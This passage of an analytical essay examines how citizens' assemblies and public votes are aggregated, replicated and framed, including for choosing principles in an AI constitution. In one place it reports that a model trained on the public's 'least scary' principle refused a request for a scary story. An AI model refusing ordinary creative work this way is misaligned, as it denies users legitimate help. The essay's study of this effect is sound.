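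Chance also affects whether a statement passes the cutoff. If participants had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement would have received about 139 votes. The animal statement would have received roughly 97 from the larger group and 42 from the smaller. The standard error of its score would be about 0.07, giving a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.78, with the cutoff well inside. A multiverse analysis that only varies the decisions leaves out this uncertainty. The analyst can include it by resampling participants with replacement many times and running every specification on each sample.

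### Merging and rewriting

Three people then independently merged similar statements and again settled their differences by consensus. Thirteen statements about reliability and honesty became eight, and ten about objectivity became four. The team merged statements so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. One could also argue that an idea deserves more weight when many people propose it independently. Anthropic kept the repetitions in its own constitution, including six uses of the word "harmless".

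Merging can change what a statement covers. The team combined "The ai should not hurt humans" with a statement against encouraging users to harm themselves or others, and the combined version mentions only encouragement. Little was lost, because another principle covered causing harm "to the user or anyone else". A statement about animals might not be covered by another principle. If "The AI should not help people mistreat animals" were merged into the principle about "anyone else", it would be unclear whether that phrase included animals.

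Finally, the team reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers. "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty" became "Choose the response that least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty", which turns a ban into a comparison. The invented developer could turn its statement into "Choose the response that contributes least to animal suffering" or "Choose the response that best acknowledges animal welfare". If asked to lay out a poultry shed, a model trained on the first might refuse or suggest fewer birds, while a model trained on the second might add a paragraph about welfare to an otherwise unchanged plan. Participants voted on neither version, so the 85.4% support applies only to the original statement, which is not used in training.

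One of the public's principles was "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution apologised and declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's wrote one. Whoever proposed the principle may have been thinking of frightening machines rather than scary fiction.

An analyst can't list every defensible way to merge and rewrite a set of statements, but several people can do it separately, as the teams did in the red-card study. Huang and colleagues already had two people split statements and three merge them. Publishing their separate versions alongside the agreed one would show how much the list depended on who compiled it.

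A different list of principles doesn't necessarily produce a noticeably different model. The two constitutions shared only about half their concepts, yet the two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Broad tests like these probably wouldn't detect the effect of one added or missing principle, so a developer checking whether the animal principle matters should use prompts about menus and poultry sheds.

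### Reading a small multiverse

The invented developer can now test its animal statement by varying three decisions. The first is whether to use two opinion groups or three. With three, the larger group splits into one with 40% of participants and 95% support and another with 30% and 88% support. The second is the score, which can be group-aware consensus, support in the least favourable group, or overall support. The third is the standard, which requires a statement to score at least as well as one with either 85% or 80% support in every group. With two groups, the 85% standard is almost exactly the cutoff of 0.723.

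| Score | Groups | 85% standard | 80% standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group-aware consensus | 2 | Out (0.644, needs 0.723) | In (0.644, needs 0.640) |
| Group-aware consensus | 3 | Out (0.585, needs 0.614) | In (0.585, needs 0.512) |
| Least favourable group | 2 | Out (70%) | Out (70%) |
| Least favourable group | 3 | Out (70%) | Out (70%) |
| Overall support | 2 | In (85.4%) | In (85.4%) |
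| Overall support | 3 | In (85.4%) | In (85.4%) |

The statement is included under 6 of the 12 specifications, but this doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that the public wants it. Rohrer and colleagues describe this mistake, which an earlier survey of multiverse reports called the "illusion of probability". The share depends on which specifications are counted. Overall support doesn't use the groups, so two of its four specifications are duplicates, and removing them leaves 4 of 10. A developer could lower the share further by adding more variants of the least-favourable-group score.

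The grid is more useful for finding out which decisions matter. Switching between two groups and three never changes the verdict, so objecting to the choice between these two groupings can't overturn the result. The choice of score matters most. The statement is always included when scored by overall support and always excluded when scored by support in the least favourable group. The standard makes a difference only under group-aware consensus. The developer therefore has to defend its scoring rule.

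### Choosing a whole list at once

All three scores rate each statement separately, so the top-scoring statements can be near-duplicates that please the same people. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared rules that handle this differently. It used answers to six questions about protest from American samples of 105 to 307 people. Participants wrote an opinion and voted on a few others, and the Remesh platform's model predicted their remaining votes.

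One rule picks the opinions with the most approvals. Another, called bridging, ranks each opinion by its approval in the political group that approves of it least. A diversity rule tries to make every opinion reasonably similar to at least one on the list. The remaining rules build on justified representation, a condition from the theory of elections. If n people are filling k places, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same opinion must include someone who approves of an opinion on the list. A balanced version also requires each selected opinion to represent about the same number of people.

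When the list was very short, the rules based on justified representation left the fewest people with nothing they approved of on the two most contested questions. Picking the most popular opinions did about as well as picking at random, or worse. As designed, bridging was best at finding an opinion that every political group could accept, and the diversity rule usually covered the range of opinion best. No rule was best on every measure. Hafid and colleagues' own rule, which combines balanced representation with diversity, gave the best compromise for lists of up to about five opinions. The main pattern held in British data with no predicted votes, though each group in that data had only five opinions to choose from.

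Yang and Bachmann also compared two rules for choosing which cultural projects to fund, using the same votes from residents of Winterthur, Switzerland. The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can pay only for projects that voter supports. With a budget of 190,000 francs, it funded more projects than choosing the most popular ones did. It also spread the money more evenly among voters, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of 0.14 instead of 0.17.

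These results probably matter less for a constitution of 75 principles, because almost everyone will approve of something on a list that long. Justified representation would also do little for animals. With 1,002 participants and 75 places, any 14 people with a shared view are a large enough group to have a claim to representation. But if all 14 want a principle about hens, a list without one still meets the condition as long as one of them approves of something else on it, such as a principle about honesty.

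### When the specifications are not equal

The psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad object that a multiverse can mislead by mixing specifications that are not equivalent. As Rohrer and colleagues summarise the argument, one specification may measure a concept less well than another, estimate a different effect or have less statistical power. Analysts should vary a decision freely only when they have good reason to think the options are equivalent. When they are unsure, they should run separate multiverses. Otherwise the spread of results reflects confusion about which question is being asked as well as uncertainty about the answer.

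Rohrer and colleagues reply that the distinctions make sense in theory but depend on judgement in practice. Researchers will often be unsure whether two options are equivalent, and some may choose the answer that supports their result. Rohrer and colleagues also think the objection is weaker when the purpose is criticism, because a critic showing that a team could easily have reported something else can fairly include any analysis the team might plausibly have run. Steegen and colleagues had accepted from the start that some options are better than others, and suggested using that knowledge to argue about the grid.

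Del Giudice and Gangestad's point applies to the invented grid. Overall support measures how many people agree, while group-aware consensus measures whether they agree across the main divisions. A developer should decide which of these it wants to measure before it looks at the votes, and then report a separate multiverse for each score. The number of groups and the treatment of missing votes are better choices to vary freely, because the developer is then asking one question and doesn't know the best way to answer it.

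A careful multiverse analysis may not settle a dispute. Rohrer and colleagues describe an example in which Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on teenagers' use of digital technology and found only a small association with well-being. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of the decisions, ran their own curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being. A convener and a critic could likewise each run hundreds of specifications and still disagree.

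### Subjects with no votes

Reanalysis can't recover views that the convener never asked for. If voters never saw a statement about animals or future people, every specification will leave both out. The omission would then look robust, because no choice of groups, score or cutoff would change it. The same problem arises when moderators reject statements before anyone can vote on them.

Short and colleagues (2026), in a guide to multiverse analysis, note that researchers also make discretionary choices when they collect data. Testing those choices requires new participants. The invented developer could ask a fresh sample to vote on the missing animal statement, but it couldn't simply add the result to the old ranking. To calculate group-aware consensus, the developer would need to know each new voter's group, so the new sample would have to vote on many of the old statements too. Their votes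 on animals might then change the groups, separating people who had voted alike when the statements covered only honesty and bias.

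## Parallel assemblies under the same or different briefings

A convener has to recruit whole new assemblies to test a briefing. Suppose the invented developer convenes two assemblies of 50 people to consider whether its model should weigh harm to animals. One hears from an animal scientist, and 64% of its members support the principle. The other hears from a poultry farmer, and 46% do. The choice of witness may have caused the difference, but two assemblies that both heard the animal scientist might have differed by just as much if one happened to include a persuasive vegetarian and the other a persuasive butcher.

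The developer therefore needs both replication, which repeats one design with new people, and variation, which deliberately changes one element of the design. A difference in results between assemblies with different briefings is evidence about the briefings only if it is clearly larger than the differences between assemblies with the same briefing. Replication alone can't reveal a bias in the design, because every copy shares it.

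### Two juries on explaining AI decisions

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries held in England in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. Both had the same programme, materials, presentations and two facilitators. A panel of three outsiders reviewed the materials for bias towards either accuracy or explanation.

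The jurors chose between three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its reasoning fully. System B was as accurate as the expert and could show which factors mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The jurors voted on four uses of AI, and the table combines both juries' results.

| Use of the system | Chose A (full explanation) | Chose B (partial explanation) | Chose C (most accurate) |
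| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The two juries voted similarly on everything except recruitment. On that question the Manchester jurors split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B. A convener who had run only one of the juries would have reported either a divided public or a 78% majority for B, the compromise, depending on the city. Chance remains a reasonable explanation. A gap this large in support for B would occur only about 2% of the time if all 36 jurors had voted independently, but they had spent days talking to each other, and the gap could have appeared in any of four votes. The two cities may also see recruitment differently. Both juries had the same briefing, so it can't explain the gap.

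The juries' agreement makes it less likely that their findings were due to chance, but it doesn't rule out bias from the witnesses they shared. Their main finding was that jurors cared more about accuracy in healthcare than elsewhere. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that the witnesses also differed between healthcare and the other uses. For the medical uses, jurors heard from people close to those the decision would affect, including a patient waiting for a kidney. For the other uses, they heard from people who would operate the system, such as recruitment agency staff. The kidney patient might have made accuracy feel urgent. A rejected job applicant might have done the same for explanations, but no applicant spoke. More juries with the same witnesses would have repeated this imbalance, but even two more that also heard from an applicant would have begun to test its effect.

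A survey provides a partial check, since it has no witnesses. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, people used a slider to trade accuracy against explainability for five applications of AI, and overall they favoured accuracy. This makes it less likely that the kidney patient created the jurors' preference for accuracy, but it doesn't show how much the witnesses contributed to the difference between medicine and recruitment. That matters for policy because the juries informed official British guidance on explaining AI decisions, and van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policy should differ by field.

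### Six sites with one background document

An American exercise used the same design at more sites but kept the sites less separate. In March 2008, 74 people at six universities from New Hampshire to California considered technologies for enhancing human abilities such as memory and strength. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) report in *National Citizens' Technology Forum* that everyone received the same 61-page background document. The group at each site met in person for one weekend at the start of the month and another at the end, and wrote its own recommendations.

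All six sites expressed concern about regulation and wanted better public information. Five sites recommended fair access to enhancements, priority for treating disease, safety monitoring, and investment to maximise the benefits. Four raised privacy, health insurance and the role of ethicists. Three raised military uses, environmental damage and the right to refuse enhancement.

Hamlett and colleagues describe this overlap as significant. The average site raised about nine of the 12 themes. But any two sites agreed on whether to raise a theme only about 61% of the time, as would be expected if each had picked nine at random. The sites did agree in a broader sense, since they could have raised hundreds of other themes. Still, a convener who ran only one site would have had an even chance of hearing nothing about the environment. None of the 12 themes was about animals or future generations.

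Other features of the exercise make the agreement look stronger than it was. The published list includes only themes that at least three sites raised. The themes are also broad, so sites that wanted a new regulatory agency and sites that wanted to strengthen the existing Food and Drug Administration both count as concerned about regulation. Between the two weekends, participants from all six sites met online for nine two-hour sessions, where they heard each other's concerns and questioned the same experts. Ideas could spread between sites, so the exercise probably understates how much six isolated groups would have differed.

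### How many assemblies a test needs

People in the same assembly hear the same arguments, so their votes tend to resemble each other. The intra-group correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of all variation in votes that lies between assemblies. If ρ is 0, members are no more alike than strangers in a survey. If ρ is 1, every assembly is unanimous. For the purpose of comparing designs, an assembly of m members is worth

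m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent people. With 50 members and a ρ of 0.05, that is 50 / 3.45, or about 14.5 people.

Suppose the developer runs two such assemblies with each briefing, recruiting 200 people in all. The 100 people given each briefing provide only as much information as 29 independent people would. With support near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the briefings is √(0.25/29 + 0.25/29) = 0.131. Using the usual threshold of 2.8 standard errors, the developer could reliably detect only differences of at least 37 percentage points. The animal scientist would have to raise support from, say, 30% to 67% for the developer to reliably detect the effect.

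Even that is optimistic, because the multiplier of 2.8 assumes that the developer already knows how much assemblies vary by chance. In fact it has to estimate this from the gap between the two assemblies that heard the scientist and the gap between the two that heard the farmer, which gives only two degrees of freedom. Estimates from so little data are often badly wrong, and allowing for this raises the multiplier to about 5.7 and the detectable difference to more than 70 points. With one assembly per briefing, the developer can't estimate chance variation at all, so it can't separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of who took part. If ρ is 0.05, two assemblies of 50 with identical briefings will regularly differ by up to 36 points, so the 18-point gap between the scientist's assembly and the farmer's could easily be due to chance.

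Enlarging each assembly barely helps, because an assembly can never count as more than 1/ρ independent people, which here is 20. An assembly of 500 counts as only 19. Adding assemblies helps more, and eight per briefing would detect a difference of 20 points, but this means recruiting 800 members. If the developer paid each of them $500, as Snohomish County did, the payments alone would come to $400,000.

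The ρ of 0.05 is an assumption, and the true value could be higher or lower depending on the subject. Taken alone, the recruitment votes in Manchester and Coventry would imply a ρ of about 0.3, while the juries' other votes would imply much less. A ρ of 0.05 raises the probability that chance would produce the recruitment gap from about 2% to about 5%.

### Changing how groups decide and who is in them

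Finnish researchers avoided some of these problems by randomising small groups instead of whole assemblies. In November 2006, 135 people considered whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. They read the same information and questioned the same panel of two members of parliament, a lobbyist for nuclear companies and a representative of an environmental organisation. They then split into 12 groups, half of which decided by secret ballot while the other half wrote a common statement. The organisers told the groups writing statements to look for wording that everyone could accept but not to force a consensus.

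*Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, 2010) found no systematic difference between the two methods in how opinions changed or in signs of social pressure. Members of the groups that wrote a statement learned more. But with six groups of about 11 people for each method and a ρ of 0.05, comparing the shares in favour of the plant could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 percentage points or more. Comparing each person's opinion before and after is more precise, but the experiment could still have missed a moderate effect on opinions.

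It also measured individual opinions, whereas a convener usually publishes the group's recommendation. If 64% of an assembly favours the animal principle, a ballot produces a clear yes. If the members instead had to agree on a common statement, they might write that the model should mention animal welfare where relevant and respect the user's choice. The developer would then train its model on different principles in the two cases, even if the members' opinions were identical.

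In spring 2012, the organisers of a second Finnish experiment surveyed people's views on immigration and randomly assigned supporters and opponents to either like-minded or mixed groups (Grönlund, Herne and Strandberg, 2018, *Disagreement and Deliberation*). Opponents became more favourable to immigration in both kinds of group, although theories of group polarisation predict that like-minded people will push each other towards extremes. On a scale from 0 to 14, where higher scores are more favourable to immigration, opponents in mixed groups moved up by 1.8 points on average. Those in like-minded groups moved up by 0.7, hardly more than the 0.5 among opponents who only filled in the surveys.

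Group composition therefore seemed to matter on the day. Of the 44 opponents in mixed groups, 14 crossed to the favourable side of the scale, compared with 6 of the 42 in like-minded groups. Three weeks later, the figures were 13 and 11. A convener who measured opinion only at the end of the event would have reported a large effect that had mostly disappeared by then. Some of the initial difference may also have been due to chance, because the opponents in mixed groups started with more extreme views and had further to move.

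The effect of composition also depends on facilitation. Grönlund and colleagues cite a later experiment in which like-minded groups did polarise when they talked freely, but not when they had a facilitator and rules for discussion. If the developer invited only AI enthusiasts, the harm might be small under one style and large under another, and an experiment that used only one style wouldn't show the difference.

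Researchers can look for such interactions by varying two elements at once. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports a laboratory experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a refugee organisation. Groups were either like-minded or mixed, and they either had to agree unanimously or used the median of their members' choices. Deliberation consistently moved the allocations towards what the researchers had defined as fair.

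### Changing the witnesses

Very few researchers have run experiments that vary what the members of an assembly read or hear. The closest example was an online deliberation about COVID-19 restrictions, held in Finland in March 2021. The organisers split 70 people in half. On Saturday, one half questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist, who emphasised basic rights and the social costs of restrictions. The other half questioned a chief physician and an epidemiologist, who worried more about people ignoring the rules. On Sunday, the halves swapped experts.

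By Saturday evening, each half had heard only one side. The half that had questioned the health experts had become clearly more supportive of binding restrictions over recommendations. This shift had reversed by Sunday evening, after they had questioned the lawyer and the sociologist. On a broader 0-to-50 index of support for restrictions, the two halves' changes differed by less than one point on each day. The order of the witnesses had no detectable lasting effect.

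This suggests that a one-sided set of witnesses can shift opinion on some questions and that hearing the other side can undo the shift. The developer could apply this by measuring opinion after the animal scientist speaks and again after the farmer. But the experiment tested a mild form of influence, since participants wrote the questions themselves and received no lectures or briefing documents. It also had only one question-and-answer session for each order of witnesses, because all five discussion groups in each half attended the same session. A sharp question or a clumsy answer in one session would have affected 35 people at once.

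According to *From Clicks to Consensus*, research has found that citizens' assemblies and similar bodies "are not easily manipulated by elite framing". The Finnish result fits that finding, but it is too little evidence to reassure someone who suspects a developer chose its witnesses to get the answer it wanted.

*Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) describes a 2012 American trial that varied the discussion rather than the briefing. The American Institutes for Research gave all participants educational materials and randomly assigned them to one of five conditions. One group only read the materials, while the others also deliberated, in formats ranging from a single two-hour session to two and a half days. Comparing the groups can show what discussion adds to a briefing, but not what effect a different briefing would have had.

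A better test would combine the two ideas. The developer could prepare two defensible briefings and give each participant one of them. Some participants would only read their briefing, while others would read it and then deliberate. Suppose support for the animal principle differs by 15 points between the two briefings among people who only read. If the difference falls to 5 points among those who deliberated, discussion removes most of the briefings' influence. If it rises to 25 points, discussion amplifies that influence, and a longer assembly would make the problem worse.

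### Two climate assemblies with different questions

Because there are few experiments, much of the evidence on framing comes from comparing assemblies that different conveners designed for their own purposes. *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025) compares Climate Assembly UK with the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate, both of which delivered their main results in 2020. Parliamentary committees asked the 108 British members how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. The 150 French members had to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in the spirit of social justice".

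The British members mostly judged scenarios and policies that experts had prepared. The French members developed their own proposals, helped to choose speakers and got a planned discussion of a carbon tax dropped. Some of their recommendations were more far-reaching, including a law against ecocide and extensive regulation of advertising. Demski and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the framing and structure of the two assemblies.

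That is plausible, but the comparison has only one assembly per design, and the designs differed in almost every respect. The French convention lasted longer and followed mass protests over fuel taxes. The British organisers selected members partly by their attitude to climate change so that the assembly would match the public. The French organisers did not, and their members were more favourable to climate policy than the French public. Any of these differences could explain the bolder proposals. Fairness also became an important theme in Britain although the question didn't mention it, so a value can shape the result even when the question omits it. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that they strongly support public participation in climate policy and that one of them facilitated a British session.

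Their evidence is stronger where they trace a recommendation back to the options members had. British members discussing travel ranked three packages of policies, and their votes split evenly between two of them. The final report combined the two, recommending a ban on new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and a cut in car use of 2–5% per decade. Members could not vote on the ban separately from the rest of a package. The French members likewise voted on blocks of proposals, so some measures may have passed because of others in the same block. If the developer paired "weigh harm to animals" with "never lecture the user" and a large majority voted for the pair, the developer would learn little about support for either instruction.

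In the last session of the British assembly, members could propose additional recommendations of their own, and 39 passed. A few were about ideas such as legislation to protect future generations, but these remained abstract principles because the organisers gave members no further evidence or help to develop them. Two proposals to reach net zero before 2050 failed, but Demski and colleagues caution against treating this as informed opposition, since the members had heard no evidence for an earlier date.

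### Many small groups

A convener who can't afford 16 assemblies could randomise briefings among small online groups. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a 2021 American exercise in which 962 people deliberated on climate and energy in 104 groups. Software gave each speaker up to 45 seconds per turn, prompted quiet members, intervened when someone was uncivil, and asked the group whether it had covered both sides before moving on. Another 661 people only answered the questionnaires. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, so groups like these can change opinions enough for a difference between briefings to matter.

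All 104 groups had the same briefing. If the organisers had written two defensible briefings and given each to half of the groups, they could have detected a difference of about 11 points. The table compares this with other designs, assuming a ρ of 0.05 and allowing for the degrees of freedom.

| Groups per briefing | Total participants | Independent people each briefing is worth | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
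| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 assemblies of 50 | 200 | 29 | over 70 points |
| 10 groups of 10 | 200 | 69 | 25 points |
| 8 assemblies of 50 | 800 | 116 | 20 points |
| 52 groups of about 9 | 962 | 341 | 11 points |

Dividing 200 people into 20 groups of ten is far more informative than dividing them into four assemblies of 50, but only if the developer keeps the groups separate. In the American exercise, groups also sent questions to experts in plenary sessions. If all the groups with one briefing attended the same plenary, the developer would again have one session per briefing, as in the Finnish experiment. Recorded testimony would avoid this, though members couldn't ask follow-up questions.

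The organisers of the 2023 British online experiment, in which every group discussed the same questions without experts, could easily have adapted it by adding two versions of testimony. To learn anything about hens, however, they would have needed a different agenda. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* reports that the nine questions were selected from a pool of about 5,500 using earlier participants' ratings of how important the topics were. People would probably give a low rating to a subject they had never considered.

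Small groups also deliberate differently from full assemblies. An hour of timed speeches may leave people closer to their first reaction to the briefing, while three weekends give them time to look for what it left out. The briefing's effect could therefore be larger or smaller in small groups than in a full assembly. A sensible plan would test several briefings in small groups, find the briefing choices that make the most difference, and spend the money for full assemblies on testing those.

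### Comparing assemblies with popular votes

Critics of assemblies often prefer a more direct test, checking whether the public later votes the same way. Webb's report for Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank, is the main recent example. It draws on a database of more than 700 exercises but rests on the 17 cases in which a public vote followed an assembly on the same subject. These cases come from Ireland, several American states and two Canadian provinces. The report's subtitle, "Less Accurate Than Tossing a Coin?", refers to its finding that voters rejected the assembly's recommendation in 10 of the 17.

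Seventeen cases are too few to support that comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate runs from about 33% to 82%, so assemblies might predict votes considerably better or considerably worse than a coin flip. The evidence that assemblies lean progressive is much stronger. Webb found that lean in 15 of the 17 cases, and if the direction were random, a count that high would occur about once in 850 tries. This assumes that the cases are independent and that Webb identified the progressive side correctly in each.

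The report concludes that Parliament should settle contentious issues involving conflicts of rights. *Citizens assemblies and mandate manufacturing*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, another free-market British think tank, makes a related complaint about motives. It notes that in 2018 the Green Alliance, an environmental group, worried that climate change was "a non-issue" for most people and recommended citizens' assemblies as part of building a mandate for action. Institutions on both sides of this argument want particular policies adopted, which is a reason to look at the evidence rather than at who commissioned it.

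According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, deliberation by a random sample is meant to show what the whole public would think under good conditions. Defenders can therefore reply that an assembly isn't supposed to predict a referendum. If learning and discussion change people's minds, an assembly should differ from voters who have done neither. But on this view almost any gap between the assembly and voters could count as a success, so defenders need separate evidence that the conditions were good. Elstub and Khoban (2023), writing before Webb's report, offer a different defence. They accept that critics have identified significant problems with the legitimacy of assemblies, but argue that making assemblies more democratic, giving them legal status and linking them properly to other institutions could reduce those problems. These changes would help with the authority version of the steering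 objection more than with the charge of bias.

Webb's average gap of 25 points could have arisen at three stages, which surveys could separate:

gap = (members before − public before) + (members after − members before) + (public before − public at the vote)

Suppose 50% of the public and 58% of assembly members favour a proposal at the start, 70% of the members favour it after deliberating, and 45% of voters support it after a campaign. Of the 25-point gap between members and voters, 8 points come from selection, 12 from the assembly and 5 from the campaign. Changing the briefing could affect only the 12 points from the assembly.

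Both selection and deliberation can push results in a progressive direction. In the Finnish immigration experiment, opponents of immigration who accepted an invitation but did not attend had more hostile views than those who attended. Among participants, every statistically significant change of opinion was towards more favourable views of immigration. A developer could see a similar pattern in a deliberation about animals if people who dislike being told what to eat decline to spend three weekends discussing it.

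Conveners can reduce the selection effect without changing the briefing. The organisers of the AI juries in Manchester and Coventry chose jurors whose comfort with automated decisions roughly matched that of 2,074 adults in a national survey. Among both the jurors and the survey respondents, 64% were not very or not at all comfortable. The developer could ask a national sample how much harm to animals matters to them and recruit members to match the answers, but it would have to question potential members before they knew what the assembly was about.

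## Groups asked to speak for future people or animals

If nobody in a deliberation has mentioned hens, or people who will be born in 2090, the convener can ask some participants to speak for them. This widens the range of interests heard more directly than adding a seed statement or witness would. It is also easy to criticize, because the convener defines the role and chooses who fills it.

### Residents of a future town

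Japanese researchers call their version Future Design and the people who take the role an imaginary future generation. In Yahaba, a town in Iwate prefecture, some groups of residents planned the town's future as themselves, while others planned it as people already living in that future. The present groups tended to work forward from current problems, while the future groups were more willing to take on slow, difficult projects. When the two sides negotiated joint plans, they chose the future groups' proposals more often.

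The difference in proposals mainly shows that people understood the instruction. The negotiation is more informative, because the present groups could have refused. But it's awkward to argue against someone speaking for your grandchildren, and two groups of present residents would also have had to compromise. *For the Sake of the Future* (2021), a Finnish study of a similar exercise, points out that the Yahaba research had very few participants and no experimental design.

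Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Experiencing the Role of Imaginary Future Generations in Decision-Making*, had Yahaba residents plan the management of public buildings from the viewpoints of both present and future generations, then used questionnaires and worksheets to analyse how their final judgements changed. A judgement reached after trying both roles is more useful to a convener than a proposal written from only one.

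### A game with later players

A 2014 laboratory game at Kochi University of Technology had a control group. The researchers arranged 180 students into 12 chains of five groups, with three students in each group. The groups in a chain played one after another, and each had ten minutes to choose between two options. For the first group, Option A paid 3,600 yen to share and Option B paid 2,700. Choosing A lowered both amounts by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged.

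A group that took an extra 900 yen cost every later group 900 yen. If every group chose A, the payment fell from 3,600 yen to 2,700, then 1,800, and so on. Groups in a chain that always chose B received 2,700 yen each.

In seven chains, one member of each group drew a card with instructions to negotiate on behalf of later groups. These representatives still took a share of their own group's money. The other five chains had no representatives.

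| Who decided or gave an opinion | Share choosing or favouring Option B |
| --- | --- |
| Groups without a representative | 28% (7 of 25) |
| Groups with a representative | 60% (21 of 35) |
| Members of groups without a representative | 28% (21 of 75) |
| Representatives | 70% (23 of 33) |
| Other members of groups with a representative | 54% (36 of 67) |

Three in ten representatives ended up favouring the option that hurt the people they were supposed to speak for, so they weren't simply doing as they were told. The other members also moved towards Option B. If their support had stayed at 28%, about 42% of all members of those groups would have favoured it. The actual figure was 59%, so the other members account for more than half of the increase.

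A questionnaire after the game classed some students as prosocial, meaning they preferred outcomes that were equal or good for everyone. About half of the groups whose three members were all prosocial chose Option B, whether or not they had a representative. The representative made a clear difference only in the other groups, as one would expect if the role added a concern that those groups lacked.

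The evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.019 suggests. The test treated the 60 decisions as independent, but each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. If decisions within a chain were correlated at only 0.2, the p-value would be about 0.07. The researchers also warn that Japanese students taking instructions from professors may have felt unusual pressure to play the part well.

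The game was also easier than most real cases. The later players were sitting in a waiting room, and everybody knew they wanted more money, whereas someone speaking for people in 2090 has to guess what those people will want.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In a version of the game run in Bangladesh, the imaginary future generation had no effect on city residents. People in rural areas, more of whom were prosocial, chose the sustainable option much more often. This is hard to reconcile with the Kochi result, where the representative helped most in the less generous groups. Anthropocene Magazine's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024) reports a study in which thinking about future generations made people more willing to sacrifice for them, but had no such effect on men. Yet more than two-thirds of the Kochi students were men. A representative arguing in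 person may persuade people whom private reflection does not, or one of these results may be due to chance.

### Imagining 2050 in Finland

The Finnish study tested a milder intervention in a real citizens' assembly. In autumn 2020, 55 residents of the Satakunta region met online for four hours to advise on its strategy for 2050. The organisers randomly divided them into ten small groups, five of which deliberated normally. The other five first listened to a recording that asked them to picture themselves in their home surroundings in 2050, no older than they were, and to imagine what they would see and read in the news. They wrote down their thoughts, and during the discussion the moderators encouraged them to consider the viewpoint of people living in 2050.

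Before and after the event, participants rated whose perspective should guide the region's planning, from 0 (current inhabitants) to 10 (future inhabitants). The average rose from 5.74 to 6.55. It rose in both sets of groups, with no significant difference between them. Overall, participants also became slightly more willing to accept higher taxes or a lower standard of living for the sake of future generations, again with no clear difference between the two sets.

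The only visible effect of the imagination exercise was that people who had done it became more likely to agree that they sometimes try to imagine how things look to future generations, which is close to what the exercise had just told them to do. They didn't find it easier than the others did to take a future perspective, and if anything found it slightly harder, possibly because they had tried to do it.

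With five groups on each side, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Every group deliberated, so there was no comparison group to show whether the increase from 5.74 to 6.55 came from deliberation. Everyone also received a background document between the two surveys and knew that the assembly was about 2050, and either could have contributed to the increase.

The researchers also asked about a direct conflict between generations. Participants chose among three flood-protection policies:

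| Policy | Floods prevented in this generation | Floods prevented in the next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

Neither deliberation nor the exercise significantly changed the answers. Every policy prevents 30 floods, so someone who cares equally about both generations has no reason to favour the later one, and the result doesn't show that participants were indifferent to it. The researchers left out an equal split because people tend to choose it to avoid the dilemma. In the Kochi game, by contrast, giving up 900 yen once saved 900 yen for each group that followed, so people could reasonably make that sacrifice and still decline to favour the later generation in Satakunta.

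The Finnish participants also spent less time in the role than people in Yahaba, who represented future residents throughout a longer, face-to-face process. The hypothetical developer could therefore expect little effect from playing a recording about hens before the discussion, and possibly more from assigning someone to speak for the hens throughout.

### Speaking for cows, bears and apple trees

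Artists and campaigners run most of the similar exercises for animals. Participedia's *De-Mooo-cracy! A performative experiment with a cow-human citizen’s assembly* describes a mock assembly in the Netherlands in October 2023. Six people wrote biographies of individual cows or future children, visited a dairy farm, and planned how cows and humans might live together in the province of Gelderland in 2050. Four spoke for living cows and two for future humans. The organisers had also planned to represent present-day humans and future cows, but recruited too few people.

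The assembly voted to phase out breeding with compensation for farmers, to end cows' status as property, and to ban killing cows except for euthanasia. Measures needed 80% consent, and almost all received 100%. All six participants cared about animal welfare or rights before they started, and five were vegetarian or vegan. A seventh recruit, a butcher, withdrew after the first session because the content conflicted with their values and professional interests. Even if the butcher had stayed and opposed everything, the other six could have passed any measure they all supported, since six out of seven is 86%.

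The exercise had no comparison group, so it can show what happens when people try the role but not whether the role changed the result. The same six people might well have passed the same measures while speaking as themselves. The organisers presented the exercise as an experimental performance, and the participants doubted whether they could represent a cow accurately.

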